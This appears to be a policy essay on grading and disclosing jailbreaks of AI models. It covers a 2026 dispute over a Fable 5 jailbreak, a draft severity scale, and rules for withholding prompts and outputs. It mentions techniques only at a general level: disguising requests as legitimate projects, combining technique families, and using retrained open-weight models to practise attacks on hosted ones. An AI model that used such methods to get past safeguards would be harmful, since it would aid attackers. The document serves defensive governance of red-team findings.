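The government treated the jailbreak as a threat to national security. Anthropic officials told the administration that the jailbreak was relatively simple, that other models could do the same, and that it didn't reveal a flaw in Fable 5's safety systems, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

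Anthropic later published tests to support this. It reported that several less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it named, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the same exploit demonstration.

Anthropic's account also depends on what it meant to block. It sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through, and calls these extra blocked requests a safety margin. In its view, Amazon's technique was a minor jailbreak that got into the safety margin but did not reach the dangerous behaviour beyond it. Willison (2026) quoted a stronger claim on his software blog: the prompts were ordinary defensive requests, and a model that refused them would be worse at fixing bugs.

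Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. Her opinion carries some weight because she had seen the evidence, although Anthropic had shown it to her.

On the Amazon technique alone, Anthropic has the better case. If an attacker can get the same result from a small, older model, blocking it in Fable 5 protects very few people. But Anthropic ran the tests itself, and its announcement left out each model's success rate and how much guidance the testers provided. A model that finds a vulnerability once in 50 attempts is much less useful than one that finds it every time, and finding one is easier when someone has already identified the right file. Officials had also heard about jailbreaks from several companies besides Amazon, so they may have been reacting to more than this report.

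The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked closely with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" it, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier to block Amazon's technique, though it maintained that the technique had produced only routine defensive work. The classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before.

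Anthropic said the new classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, but its announcement didn't include the number of attempts. If the technique had succeeded once in 200 attempts, the block rate would be over 99%, but the technique's true success rate could still plausibly be nearly 3%. The 99% figure also covers only the technique that Amazon reported. Anthropic added that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Their assessment supports the safeguards in general, but it isn't an independent check of the 99% figure.

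Counting jailbreaks wouldn't have settled the dispute either, because eleven minor jailbreaks may matter less than one universal one. 0DIN's *One jailbreak made headlines. We already had 11* says that 0DIN had a list of eleven jailbreaks for Fable 5 before the shutdown made the news. According to Anthropic, every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by the end of June was minor.

### Anthropic's draft severity scale

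After the shutdown, Anthropic began drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. They also planned a shared playbook for responding to jailbreaks, according to Fortune (2026). The first public draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale (CJS) appeared in July. It rates a jailbreak on four axes. The first two describe what the attacker gains, and the last two describe how soon the jailbreak could become a real problem.

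| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools, including weaker AI models, can do the same | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds experts up |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works across many targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
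| Discoverability | It takes months of specialist work to find, or a trusted reporter has kept it secret | It is public, or very easy to find |

Capability gain concerns expertise in hacking, while ease of weaponisation concerns skill with language models. A jailbreak might require an expert prompter but produce work that would impress a professional hacker, or it might be simple to use and help only beginners. Anthropic also lowers the capability gain rating if, as with Birch's model, many of the outputs are wrong and the attacker needs expertise to pick out the good ones.

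The grader adds the four scores and converts the total into one of five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0, however broad or easy the jailbreak is. Mitchell (2026) gives examples of the highest and lowest levels in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*. A public prompt that disables safety behaviour across many kinds of attack gets CJS-4, and a harmless demonstration found in common tutorials gets CJS-0.

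Graders can raise the computed severity level but can't lower it. They might raise it if one output is dangerous enough by itself, such as a new critical vulnerability in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable. They can also raise it if a fix is unlikely soon, or if the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with other known ones.

Log4Shell, the severe logging-tool flaw described earlier, shows how capability gain depends on the date. Anthropic imagines someone jailbreaking a model to find the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could. This would be a serious jailbreak. If the model did the same thing today, the attacker would gain nothing, because the flaw is public and every scanner detects it.

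By this logic, Amazon's technique would probably have scored zero for capability gain and been rated CJS-0, provided that Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is sound. That zero would have ended the scoring before the jailbreak's simplicity was considered. Otherwise, Anthropic's argument that the jailbreak was "relatively simple" would have supported a higher severity rating, since simple jailbreaks are rated as more dangerous on the scale.

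### Grading Alder, Birch and Cedar

The scale applies only to the cyberattack part of the researcher's finding. Suppose the specialists decide that a public tool could provide everything in Birch's few useful answers about cyberattacks. The capability gain is then zero, so the finding about Birch is graded CJS-0.

Cedar's finding probably gets the same grade, but for a more worrying reason. Attackers can retrain Cedar's open-weight model to stop refusing, so they gain little from the jailbreak. The grade covers only the jailbreak, so the platform should separately record any danger from the model itself.

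Alder's answers would speed up experienced attackers, even compared with a retrained copy of Cedar's model. The jailbreak works on most of the cyber requests, and each attempt has a 40% chance of success, so an attacker has a 64% chance of getting an answer within two tries. Alder's finding therefore scores high on the first three axes, but zero on discoverability because the researcher has kept it secret. The exact level depends on the cut-offs between the bands, but the total would be well above zero.

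Because the finding scored zero for discoverability, it received a lower grade than it would have if the researcher had posted her method online. A platform that tied its bounties to the total would therefore pay responsible researchers less than careless ones. It could avoid this by basing the payment on the first three axes and using discoverability only to decide how quickly to act. A secret method can also be easy to rediscover, so staff should estimate how long a capable stranger would need to find it.

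CNAS proposed a different set of axes for the US government: universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. Universality and diffusion roughly match Anthropic's breadth and discoverability. Unlocks measures how dangerous the resulting content is, with low ratings for capabilities that are already available. Depth, which has no direct equivalent in Anthropic's scale, covers whether the jailbreak works in a single exchange, over a longer conversation, or while the model works by itself on a long task.

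Depth matters because a model that carries out an attack helps a criminal more than one that answers a question about it. According to CNAS, Anthropic's documentation for Fable 5 reported that the UK's AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to long tasks within days. The researcher in the running example tested only single prompts, so staff should test longer tasks before they treat Alder's grade as final, and should state which kinds of use they tested.

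CNAS's axes also work outside cybersecurity, so staff can use them for the chemical and biological answers. Alder's jailbreak rates high for universality because it works across several unrelated fields. It also rates high for unlocks if the specialists conclude that its weapons advice adds to what is already available. It rates low for diffusion while only the researcher and the platform have it. CNAS doesn't combine these ratings into a total, so the government would still have to decide which combination justifies a strong response.

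Biology needs more specific guidance. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish rubrics detailed enough for a domain expert to apply, and name BioTIER as one standard that a biology rubric could draw on. A good rubric would probably need to cover which step of a project the answer helps with, whether that step is hard for the people most likely to attempt it, and whether they could find the same help in a library. Cyber baselines may change within months as new models appear, but a hard step in laboratory work can stay hard for years. A biology grade might therefore stay valid longer, although staff would have more trouble testing whether it was right in the first place.

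The platform grades Alder's case as severe overall, mainly because of the weapons advice. It grades Birch's as minor, with a note to retest if the model improves. Cedar's jailbreak adds little, but the model's answers justify a warning to people outside the company.

### What a total can hide

Adding scores is reasonable if the scale is logarithmic, as Anthropic suggests its own is in spirit. Suppose the risk $R$ is roughly the product of capability gain $G$, breadth $B$, ease of weaponisation $W$ and discoverability $D$. Then

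$$\log R = \log G + \log B + \log W + \log D,$$

and adding points has the same effect as multiplying the underlying quantities. This works only if a point on any axis multiplies the risk by about the same amount, and Anthropic's draft gives no evidence that it does.

Suppose one jailbreak scores 4 for capability gain, 1 for ease of weaponisation and 0 for the rest. Another scores 1 for capability gain, 2 for breadth and 1 on each of the other axes. Both total 5. The first might help an expert attack one critical system, while the second gives many beginners slightly better versions of tools they already have. A government would want to respond to them very differently. Graders can choose to raise the first jailbreak's level, but then the level depends mostly on their judgement and little on the total.

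*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) describes a more rigorous way to estimate how much an AI system adds to cyber risk. Security experts give estimates with confidence intervals, and many simulations then combine these into a range of possible outcomes. The range shows how unsure the experts are, which a single severity level does not. The method would be too slow for an urgent report, but a platform could use it once a year on past cases to check whether findings graded High were several times worse than those graded Medium.

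A severity grade also leaves out how people use the model. The newsletter Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares a customer service chatbot with a model that controls a company's computer systems. The same jailbreak could be a nuisance in the chatbot and a disaster in the other model. The newsletter also notes that CVSS, the severity score for software flaws, has a similar weakness, and that the US government has stopped using it to set repair deadlines for federal agencies. A jailbreak platform can't investigate every business that uses a model, but it can report whether a jailbreak works when the model has tools and can act by itself, which a business would need to know.

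### When the baseline moves

Anthropic measures capability gain against existing tools, which prevents overreaction to things that attackers can already do. But it also means that a grade can go out of date even if the jailbroken model does not change. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) notes that a capability that is advanced today may later become common defensive practice. A grade therefore needs a date and a list of the tools that staff compared the model with.

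The severity grade can depend on which existing tools a jailbroken model is compared with. Suppose the same jailbreak made both Alder's and Birch's models give excellent hacking advice. Alder could argue that its jailbreak adds nothing, because attackers can already jailbreak Birch's model, and Birch could say the same about Alder's. Both findings would then be graded CJS-0, although together they give attackers something new. The platform should exclude from the comparison any capability that depends on a jailbreak the companies could still repair. It should include a retrained open-weight model, because attackers will keep access to it whatever the companies do.

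Even with this rule, one company's careless release can lower the severity grades for flaws in other companies' models. If a new open-weight model freely gives expert hacking help, a jailbreak that gets similar help from a closed model is graded as less severe, although the total danger has gone up. The lower grade is right for deciding whether to take the closed model offline, since doing so would achieve little. But it would be misleading in a public record that claimed to show whether AI was becoming safer. That record should also report what the model could do in absolute terms, so that readers don't mistake a lower grade for a fix.

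### Who assigns the grade

Developers currently grade most reports themselves. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that this encourages developers to understate severity, because companies like to boast that their models withstood outside testing. Vague definitions make understatement easier. In its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, Anthropic looks for universal jailbreaks, which it defines as techniques that reliably get forbidden answers whatever the prompt. Alder's jailbreak worked on 26 of the researcher's 30 requests and in about 40% of attempts, and graders could reasonably disagree about whether that is reliable.

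The floor in Anthropic's scale offers limited protection. A developer can't lower the level after adding up the scores, but it can give lower scores to begin with. The temptation is greatest on capability gain, because a zero there ends the process. Anthropic's defence of Fable 5 also depended on this axis, and Anthropic drafted the scale just after the dispute. These are good reasons for someone other than the developer to do the comparison with weaker models, although the Log4Shell example is a convincing argument for the axis itself.

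Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that an independent expert hear appeals against a developer's grade. The developer could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and would have to include such cases in its published statistics. A company that regularly overruled the experts would then have to explain why, even if every jailbreak stayed secret. But the researcher has to know the grade before she can appeal, and a confidentiality agreement may prevent her from getting a second opinion first.

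Resilient Cyber favours moving the scale to a body outside the companies, preferably OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software weaknesses. OWASP is developing a broader scoring system for AI flaws called AIVSS, and the newsletter's author discloses being a founding member of it. Other founding members come from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, so the companies would still have influence, but they would share it with government agencies and other organisations. That is still an improvement on four companies drafting the rules for their own models.

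In a dispute like the one over Fable 5, a platform could have two graders separately score the jailbreak on a severity scale before either heard from the developer or the government. It could then publish the score on each axis of the scale, the number of attempts and the models used for comparison, and let the developer attach a short objection. If the graders disagreed by a full level, the platform should publish both grades, because an average would hide the disagreement that officials most need to know about.

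## Deciding what to withhold from the public

Once staff have graded a finding, they have to decide which parts of it to publish, because some parts are much more useful to attackers than others. Publishing the whole finding would give attackers a working jailbreak, but the public would stay as uninformed as it is now if staff published none of it.

### The layers of a finding

The table splits a finding into six layers and lists what each kind of reader would gain from each layer. Defenders include the developer's engineers, and buyers are companies choosing a model.

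| Layer | Defender | Buyer | Researcher | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| That the finding exists | A reason to look for misuse | A reason to question the developer | Credit, and a count of failures | Very little |
| Which models it affects | Knows who has to act | Can compare products | Can study how flaws transfer | A shorter list of targets |
| How severe it is | Knows what to repair first | Can judge the risk of using the model | Can follow trends | A hint about which target is worth the effort |
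| The general class of technique | Can test other models for it | Little | A direction for new defences | A much shorter search |
| The exact prompts | Can reproduce and repair the flaw | Almost nothing | Can test defences properly | A working attack, until the repair |
| The model's answers | Can judge the danger, with expert help | Nothing | Material for studying how to grade answers | Dangerous knowledge, even after the repair |

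A public record could be quite informative without including any prompts, because the first three layers give buyers nearly everything they need. The last three contain most of what attackers want, though researchers would lose the most if the platform withheld them.

The hardest decision is whether to publish the class of technique. A small developer that had not been warned could use it to test its own model, but it also saves attackers time. Suppose attackers know 50 classes of technique, a jailbreak combines two of them, and testing one pair takes four hours. There are 1,225 pairs, so an attacker who tries them in random order needs about 2,450 hours on average. If one of the two classes is public, the average falls to 100 hours. If both are public, the attacker needs four hours. Real attackers don't search at random, so the true saving is smaller, but naming both classes still leaves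 them far less to search than naming one.

### How true information does harm

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) introduced the terms usually used for these dangers. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a capable person can develop without the details. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to an especially powerful option, even if it is already public.

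In a red-team finding, the prompts and answers are data hazards, and the class of technique is an idea hazard. Model names and grades are mostly attention hazards.

Bostrom thinks that drawing attention to dangerous information can do harm even if anyone can look it up, which he calls an attention hazard. There are countless ways to do harm, so an attacker has to search for a good one, and anyone who singles out the best options shortens the search. Someone looking for a jailbreak on social media has to sort through many posts that exaggerate or describe methods that no longer work. If a platform confirmed that the method in one post works on a current model, it would do the sorting for them. Staff can tell the developer immediately, but they shouldn't link to the post or endorse it until the developer has fixed the problem.

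Clumsy secrecy also attracts attention. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Redacting the most interesting lines of a public record would encourage people to fill them in. It would be better to give every record the same few fields, with none for prompts or answers, so that the worst findings look like the rest.

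Bostrom's typology covers the harms of information and deliberately leaves out the benefits, so the platform can't use it alone to decide whether to publish. A data hazard may still be worth publishing if defenders need it more than attackers do.

### When publishing helps defenders more

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, give a way to compare how much a publication helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. The help to attackers depends heavily on "counterfactual possession", which is whether they would get the knowledge anyway, either by discovering it independently or by learning it from other attackers. They must also be able to understand the publication and apply it.

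The people who gain most from a published finding are in a "Goldilocks zone", with enough skill to use the information but not enough to discover it. The zone depends on what the platform publishes. A general insight helps skilled attackers who were already close to finding the rest themselves, while a finished tool helps people with little skill. A jailbreak prompt is a finished tool because anyone can paste it into a chatbot, so publishing one widens the zone to include almost everyone who couldn't have written it.

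Publication helps defenders if it tells them something new, if it prompts more people to work on a solution, and if people can put a good solution in place at reasonable cost. Software flaws usually meet these conditions, so publishing them often improves security. Flaws in locks often don't meet them. In 2003, for example, a computer security researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system, and locksmiths accused him of being irresponsible.

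Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will increase misuse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They wrote in the year after OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-2, an early text generator, and were mostly worried about fake text and voices, which exploit people's trust and are hard to defend against. A jailbreak of a model on the developer's own servers is closer to a software flaw, since one company can repair it for everyone. Their framework therefore supports publishing a repaired jailbreak more than their general conclusion suggests.

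The model's answers are different because they can help attackers more than defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better bunker. Similarly, an attacker can use most of a correct recipe for a chemical weapon, while a hospital preparing for an attack mainly needs to know which chemical to expect.

Shevlane and Dafoe also reject a common excuse for publishing, that someone else will soon publish the same thing. If every researcher reasoned this way, they would all publish, and each could blame the others. They want each researcher to ask which decision he or she would like the whole field to make. A platform is well placed to follow this advice because it makes the same decision hundreds of times.

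### The bird flu papers

Biologists tried withholding part of a finding in 2011, and it went badly. Two teams had altered H5N1, a bird flu virus, so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use to study how flu might spread between people. Ron Fouchier's team in the Netherlands sent its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin sent one to *Nature*. Before it was altered, H5N1 had killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it, though that figure left out anyone who never saw a doctor.

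US officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of advisers with security clearance, to review both papers. In December 2011 all 23 members recommended removing key details and sharing them only with researchers who needed them, as Holtcamp (2012) recounts in *One Study, Two Paths*. The recommendation wasn't binding, but the journals accepted it. *Science* agreed on the condition that the government write a transparent plan for giving the missing details to responsible scientists who asked.

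At a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries called for full publication. The US government then asked the board to review revised versions. In March the board unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and voted 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some scientific corrections.

NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the reasons on both sides of the vote. The majority thought the revised papers wouldn't let anyone misuse the research in the near future, partly because the mutations didn't seem to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. They also thought knowing the mutations could help laboratories watch for dangerous strains, and withholding them could damage international cooperation on flu. The minority thought Fouchier's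 paper would directly enable misuse, and doubted that surveillance systems could make much use of the mutations soon.

Ken Berns, a board member, told Holtcamp the board had found that redaction wouldn't work because there was no good international system for passing the details to people who needed them, and no agency was willing to run one. Both the new evidence and the lack of a system favoured publication, so we can't tell from the board's reversal which mattered more. But all 18 voting members agreed that scientists urgently needed a way to share sensitive results. The lesson for an AI platform is to write its access rules and find someone to administer them before it withholds any findings.

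Access should be easier to arrange for jailbreaks than for the H5N1 mutations, because only a handful of developers can repair the leading models, while any laboratory that monitors flu might have wanted the mutations. Late intervention is a problem in both cases. By the time the board saw the H5N1 papers, the teams had finished the experiments and written them up, and Holtcamp notes that it is virtually impossible to control how a finished manuscript spreads. A jailbreak researcher may likewise have shared the method with colleagues before contacting the platform, so the platform should ask on its intake form who else has a copy.

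### Do attackers use published jailbreaks?

In early 2025, Computer Weekly reported that Google had seen attackers try publicly known jailbreak prompts on its Gemini model in a "handful" of cases. One hacking group copied public prompts into Gemini and added simple coding requests. Gemini answered one request but refused a follow-up. SC Media, covering the same research, said the attackers often pasted basic prompts from the internet and that these jailbreaks failed.

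This is only weak evidence that publishing jailbreaks is safe. Google could count only the attempts it recognised, and successful attempts may be harder to recognise than those that trigger a refusal. The attackers may also have failed because Google had already blocked widely known prompts. If so, the danger lies between publication and repair, which supports withholding prompts until the flaw is fixed. Attackers have also become more ambitious, and Google Cloud later described malware that uses Gemini to rewrite its own code to avoid detection, although this doesn't show that the attackers used a published jailbreak.

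The reports about Boko Haram that Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite suggest that attackers also spread jailbreaks without help from publications. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at Cambridge, conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members of the group. According to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*, she found that ISIS representatives had used a projector and a big screen to train commanders to get past safety filters. *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks* (Chow, 2026) reports that former members said their foreign trainers used laptops with encryption software. In *Boko Haram Uses AI to Make Bombs, Plot Operations* (Aleke, 2026), former fighters describe getting past restrictions by pretending that their requests were for legitimate projects.

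These are former fighters' recollections, and they may overstate how much the chatbots helped. By their own account, one technique the group developed with AI's help killed 18 of its fighters in training. But the interviews support an argument against secrecy. If organised groups teach jailbreaking in person, a platform that keeps its prompts secret won't stop them. Longpre and colleagues add that people already post many jailbreaks on social media, sometimes irresponsibly.

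The argument is strongest for methods that already circulate. Once thousands of people have a prompt, withholding another copy achieves little, though the platform can still avoid confirming that it works. The argument is much weaker for a new universal jailbreak that only one researcher knows. Training in person also reaches only people with the right contacts, while anyone can read a web page, including someone planning an attack alone. Withholding prompts mostly protects against such lone attackers, and mostly before the vulnerability is fixed.

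### Three rules compared

Transluce, a non-profit evaluator, discloses by default, with listed exceptions. Its information-hazard exception allows it to withhold information that would foreseeably do more harm than good, such as specific details for producing chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. This exception applies especially to open-weight models and other systems that nobody can feasibly repair. Transluce may also give developers more detail than it gives the public.

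A platform's evaluation-integrity exception lets it withhold some attack prompts to check whether a repair does more than block the prompts in the report. For example, the platform could give the developer 20 of 30 test prompts and keep 10 for the retest. If the repaired model resists the 20 but fails on the other 10, the repair is too narrow.

This seems like a good reason to withhold information, but staff shouldn't overuse it, because engineers who see too few examples may not be able to find the cause of a problem. Transluce promises to try to provide specific, representative and reproducible examples. Both exceptions say that Transluce "may" withhold information, so much depends on its staff's judgement. That is manageable for an organisation publishing its own research, but a platform that publishes other people's findings needs firmer rules so that researchers know what they can expect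 to publish.

0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty, gives each finding it publishes a short abstract, a severity rating and a test score. In August 2026 the first ten findings listed were all rated low severity, though six had a test score of 100. Several abstracts name a combination of techniques, which helps a skilled attacker a good deal, as the calculation with 50 classes shows. This much detail may be acceptable for old, low-severity findings, but it would be reckless for a severe jailbreak that still works somewhere.

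Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a simpler rule, under which researchers keep full prompts and harmful outputs confidential but can publish a high-level account once the flaw is fixed or a set period has passed. Researchers could also tell governments and other affected developers. Unlike with a balancing test, researchers would know in advance that they can't publish the prompts and outputs. However, "high level" could mean anything from "we found a universal jailbreak" to a paragraph that lets an expert rebuild it.

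A platform could clarify what researchers may disclose by publishing a short list of broad families of attack technique, perhaps eight. Once a flaw was fixed, researchers could name the family the attack belonged to, but anything more specific would need approval. Such broad categories would do little to help attackers find a working method, but they would show policymakers which kinds of attack keep succeeding. Researchers might find this frustrating, since the details are usually the cleverest part of their work. They could still present those details to approved colleagues and publish them later, when the method had stopped working.

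### Filtering the submissions

Even with fixed fields, the platform will receive a lot of free text, including titles, summaries and the accounts researchers want to publish. Any of these could contain a prompt or a dangerous answer. Software can check each submission first and send suspicious ones to a person.

Suppose 1,000 submissions arrive and 60 contain hazardous material in the text meant for publication. A filter catches 95% of those 60 and wrongly flags 10% of the rest.

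| | Hazardous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged for human review | 57 | 94 | 151 |
| Passed by the filter | 3 | 846 | 849 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

The reviewers read 151 submissions instead of 1,000, and 57 of those 151, or 38%, are hazardous. More generally, if a share $p$ of submissions is hazardous, the filter catches a share $s$ of them and it wrongly flags a share $f$ of the rest, then the hazardous share of the flagged pile is

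$$\frac{sp}{sp + f(1-p)}.$$

If only 1% of submissions were hazardous, about 9% of those flagged by the same filter would be hazardous. Reviewers who see mostly false alarms may start to skim. Holtcamp describes a screening exercise in which researchers checked 734 biology registration documents, flagged 1.6% of them as possibly dangerous, and decided on closer review that none contained anything readily usable to harm the public. A jailbreak platform would probably find a higher share of hazardous submissions, since it invites reports about dangerous subjects.

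The three missed submissions matter more than the 94 false alarms, because a false alarm takes a reviewer perhaps 20 minutes, but nobody can take back a published recipe. The platform should therefore set the filter to flag more submissions. If a stricter setting caught 99% of the hazardous submissions and wrongly flagged 30% of the others, reviewers would read about 341 submissions, and expected misses would fall from 3 to 0.6. That is about 26 extra hours of reading for each additional hazardous submission kept out of the public record, which is worthwhile if even a few of them concern weapons.

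Reviewers make mistakes too. If they wrongly clear 5% of the 57 hazardous submissions in the first example, about three more get through, as many as the filter missed. A second reader for anything about weapons would help. Staff should also read a random sample of what the filter passes, though this works better for estimating the miss rate over a year than for catching individual cases. Reading 10% of the 849 passed submissions gives only about a 27% chance of finding any of the three that the filter missed.

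The filter is safest as a backup to limiting which fields are published. If the public record contains only a date, a model name, a grade and one of eight families, most hazardous text cannot be published even when the filter misses it.

### How withholding goes wrong

Readers can sometimes rebuild what an editor has removed. If an editor blacks out a few words of a jailbreak prompt, the remaining text helps an attacker guess them, and the attacker can check each guess by trying it on the model. Checking a guess about the H5N1 mutations would have required a specialised laboratory. Partial redaction is therefore considerably weaker for prompts than it was for the flu papers, so the platform should withhold whole prompts and write its summary from scratch. Before publication, a tester who hasn't seen the file could spend a day trying to rebuild the jailbreak from the draft record, which reveals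 too much if the tester succeeds.

Records that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together. One record might name the family of techniques used, and another might mention that the same researcher broke a second company's model on the same day. The researcher's conference talk might then describe what the two models have in common. No editor would have approved all of this in one document. Staff need to compare each draft with earlier records and the researcher's public statements. They can't foresee everything others will publish later, which is a reason to leave out details that no reader needs.

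Secrecy can also protect people who simply don't want to look bad. Bostrom calls the risk of reputational damage from true information an embarrassment hazard, and companies' reputations are worth billions of dollars. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that current confidentiality agreements protect developers' reputations more than they protect the public. A developer that wants to hide an awkward finding will naturally call it dangerous, and outsiders can't check because the evidence is secret.

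The platform could require anyone who asks for secrecy to say exactly what they want withheld, what kind of attacker it would help, and what that attacker could do with it. A developer could easily give such reasons for withholding a prompt, but would struggle to explain how a criminal would benefit from knowing that a flaw took five months to fix. The platform should follow the same rule when it wants to keep its own mistakes secret, such as a wrong grade or a leaked file.

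However, there is a reasonable case for keeping the reviewers' discussions private. Bostrom cites a study that found evidence that publishing detailed transcripts of US Federal Reserve policy meetings discouraged members from voicing dissent. As a compromise, a platform could publish its decisions to withhold in the same form as NSABB's document, which gives the vote and the arguments on each side without recording who said what.

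### Who can see the withheld file

Different people need different parts of the withheld file. An engineer repairing a model needs the prompts but rarely the full weapons instructions they produced. A chemist grading those instructions doesn't need to know how the tester got them. If the platform stores prompts and answers separately, it can give most people only the part they need, which limits what a careless or dishonest person can leak.

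| Who | What they can see | On what terms |
|---|---|---|
| Affected developers | Enough prompts to reproduce and repair the flaw, and short extracts of answers | Named staff only; no use beyond repair and testing |
| Specialist graders | A sample of answers, without the prompts | On the platform's own computers |
| Government bodies | The grade, the affected models and, if they need to test, the prompts | A written reason for each request |
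| Approved researchers | Results of experiments that use the prompts | They run the experiments on the platform's servers |
| Suppliers and other outside defenders | The product or order to watch for | A private warning, without the method |

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) similarly recommend that audits of AI companies produce a summarised or redacted report for the public and a full one for boards, executives and sometimes regulators. They suggest showing very sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also propose using AI to summarise material too sensitive to share directly. That could help with long transcripts, but a summary of a dangerous answer can itself be dangerous, so a person would have to check it first.

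The hard part is deciding who counts as an approved researcher. The editors of *Science* wanted the H5N1 details to reach every responsible scientist who asked, but no agency would judge the requests. A platform that approved only people from famous universities would exclude many good jailbreak researchers, who often work alone. It could instead approve people based on their record of careful reports, or let a known researcher vouch for a newcomer and share responsibility for any leak. Either approach would exclude some people unfairly, but this matters less if they can still have experiments run for them.

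### Keeping the file from thieves

Bostrom describes a "knowing-too-much hazard", in which having information makes someone a target. A platform with a collection of working jailbreaks and its staff would both face this hazard, and the most effective protection is to keep fewer jailbreaks.

The number of unrepaired jailbreaks in storage depends on how fast they arrive and how long repairs take. If 10 arrive each month and developers take three months on average to repair them, the platform holds about 30 at any time. Cutting the average repair time to one month reduces that to 10. After three years the platform would also hold more than 300 repaired jailbreaks, which are less valuable to a thief, although some may work again on later models. The unrepaired ones deserve the strictest protection, such as encrypted storage on computers with no internet connection and a rule that two people must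 approve each access.

The platform doesn't need to keep the model's answers for long. Staff need the prompts to retest a repair, but the retest produces new answers. Once the experts have graded a finding and the time for appeals has passed, staff could delete the dangerous answers and keep the experts' written assessment. They could also keep a cryptographic fingerprint of each transcript, a short code that would reveal whether another copy had changed. But if a dispute like the one over Fable 5 broke out a year later, nobody could reread the deleted evidence. A court might also order the platform to preserve the answers. Deleting weapons instructions still seems worthwhile because it reduces the risk of theft.

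Staff can also make leaks easier to trace by giving each recipient a slightly different copy of the file. They should plan to tell every affected developer within hours if someone steals the prompts, because the jailbreaks may be in use before anyone has blocked them.

### Later release and appeals

Withheld prompts shouldn't stay secret forever by default. Staff could review each file once a year, test the method on the strongest current models, and release the prompts if the method no longer works on any model that matters. They would hold back some prompts for future tests, under an exception like Transluce's for evaluation integrity. Accurate weapons instructions should never be released, since their danger doesn't depend on any model. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to expire automatically when the assumptions behind them stop being true. Decisions to withhold could work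 the same way. Each would state what makes the material dangerous and lapse when a test shows that this has changed.

Researchers, developers and outsiders will all disagree with some decisions. A researcher may want to publish more, a developer may want to publish less, and a journalist may suspect a cover-up. One outside expert with access to the file could hear appeals from all three within a fixed period, perhaps two weeks. Prompts and answers should stay secret during an appeal, because publication can't be undone. But a developer's appeal shouldn't delay publication of the basic facts of the finding, because every developer would then have a reason to appeal every time.

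Brundage and colleagues suggest giving companies a structured chance to correct factual errors without letting them influence the conclusions. For example, a developer could show that the platform had tested the wrong version of its model, but couldn't demand a gentler description of an accurate result.

### What the public learns about Alder, Birch and Cedar

The researcher's jailbreak works on models from all three imaginary companies. Staff graded Alder's case as severe and Birch's as minor. Cedar's model is open-weight, so the jailbreak adds little to what an attacker can already do with it. But specialists read 24 answers and found that 6 would help an attacker.

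The platform should publish a separate record for each company, and reveal that the same jailbreak worked on all three models only after Alder and Birch have repaired theirs. A single record naming all three companies would put Alder at risk. An attacker who read it could download Cedar's model, practise on it with unlimited attempts and no account to ban, and then use whatever worked against Alder's model.

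| Layer | Alder and Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|
| That the finding exists | Public | Public |
| Which models | Named, without mentioning the others until both repairs are in place | Named, without mentioning the others until both repairs are in place |
| How severe | Severe for Alder, minor for Birch | The jailbreak adds little, but the model gives some dangerous help |
| Class of technique | One broad family, after both repairs | The same family, at the same time |
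| Exact prompts | Withheld, with a yearly review | Withheld for as long as they endanger hosted models |
| Answers | Never public | Never public |

Cedar's prompts need their own release rule because no repair will reach every copy of its model. If the platform waited until the method failed everywhere, the prompts would stay secret indefinitely. Transluce's exception for open-weight models makes more sense for withholding the answers, which anyone can use, than for withholding the prompts, because attackers can use a retrained copy of Cedar's model instead. Once the method no longer works on Alder's, Birch's or any other strong hosted model, publishing the prompts would give attackers little that they don't already have.

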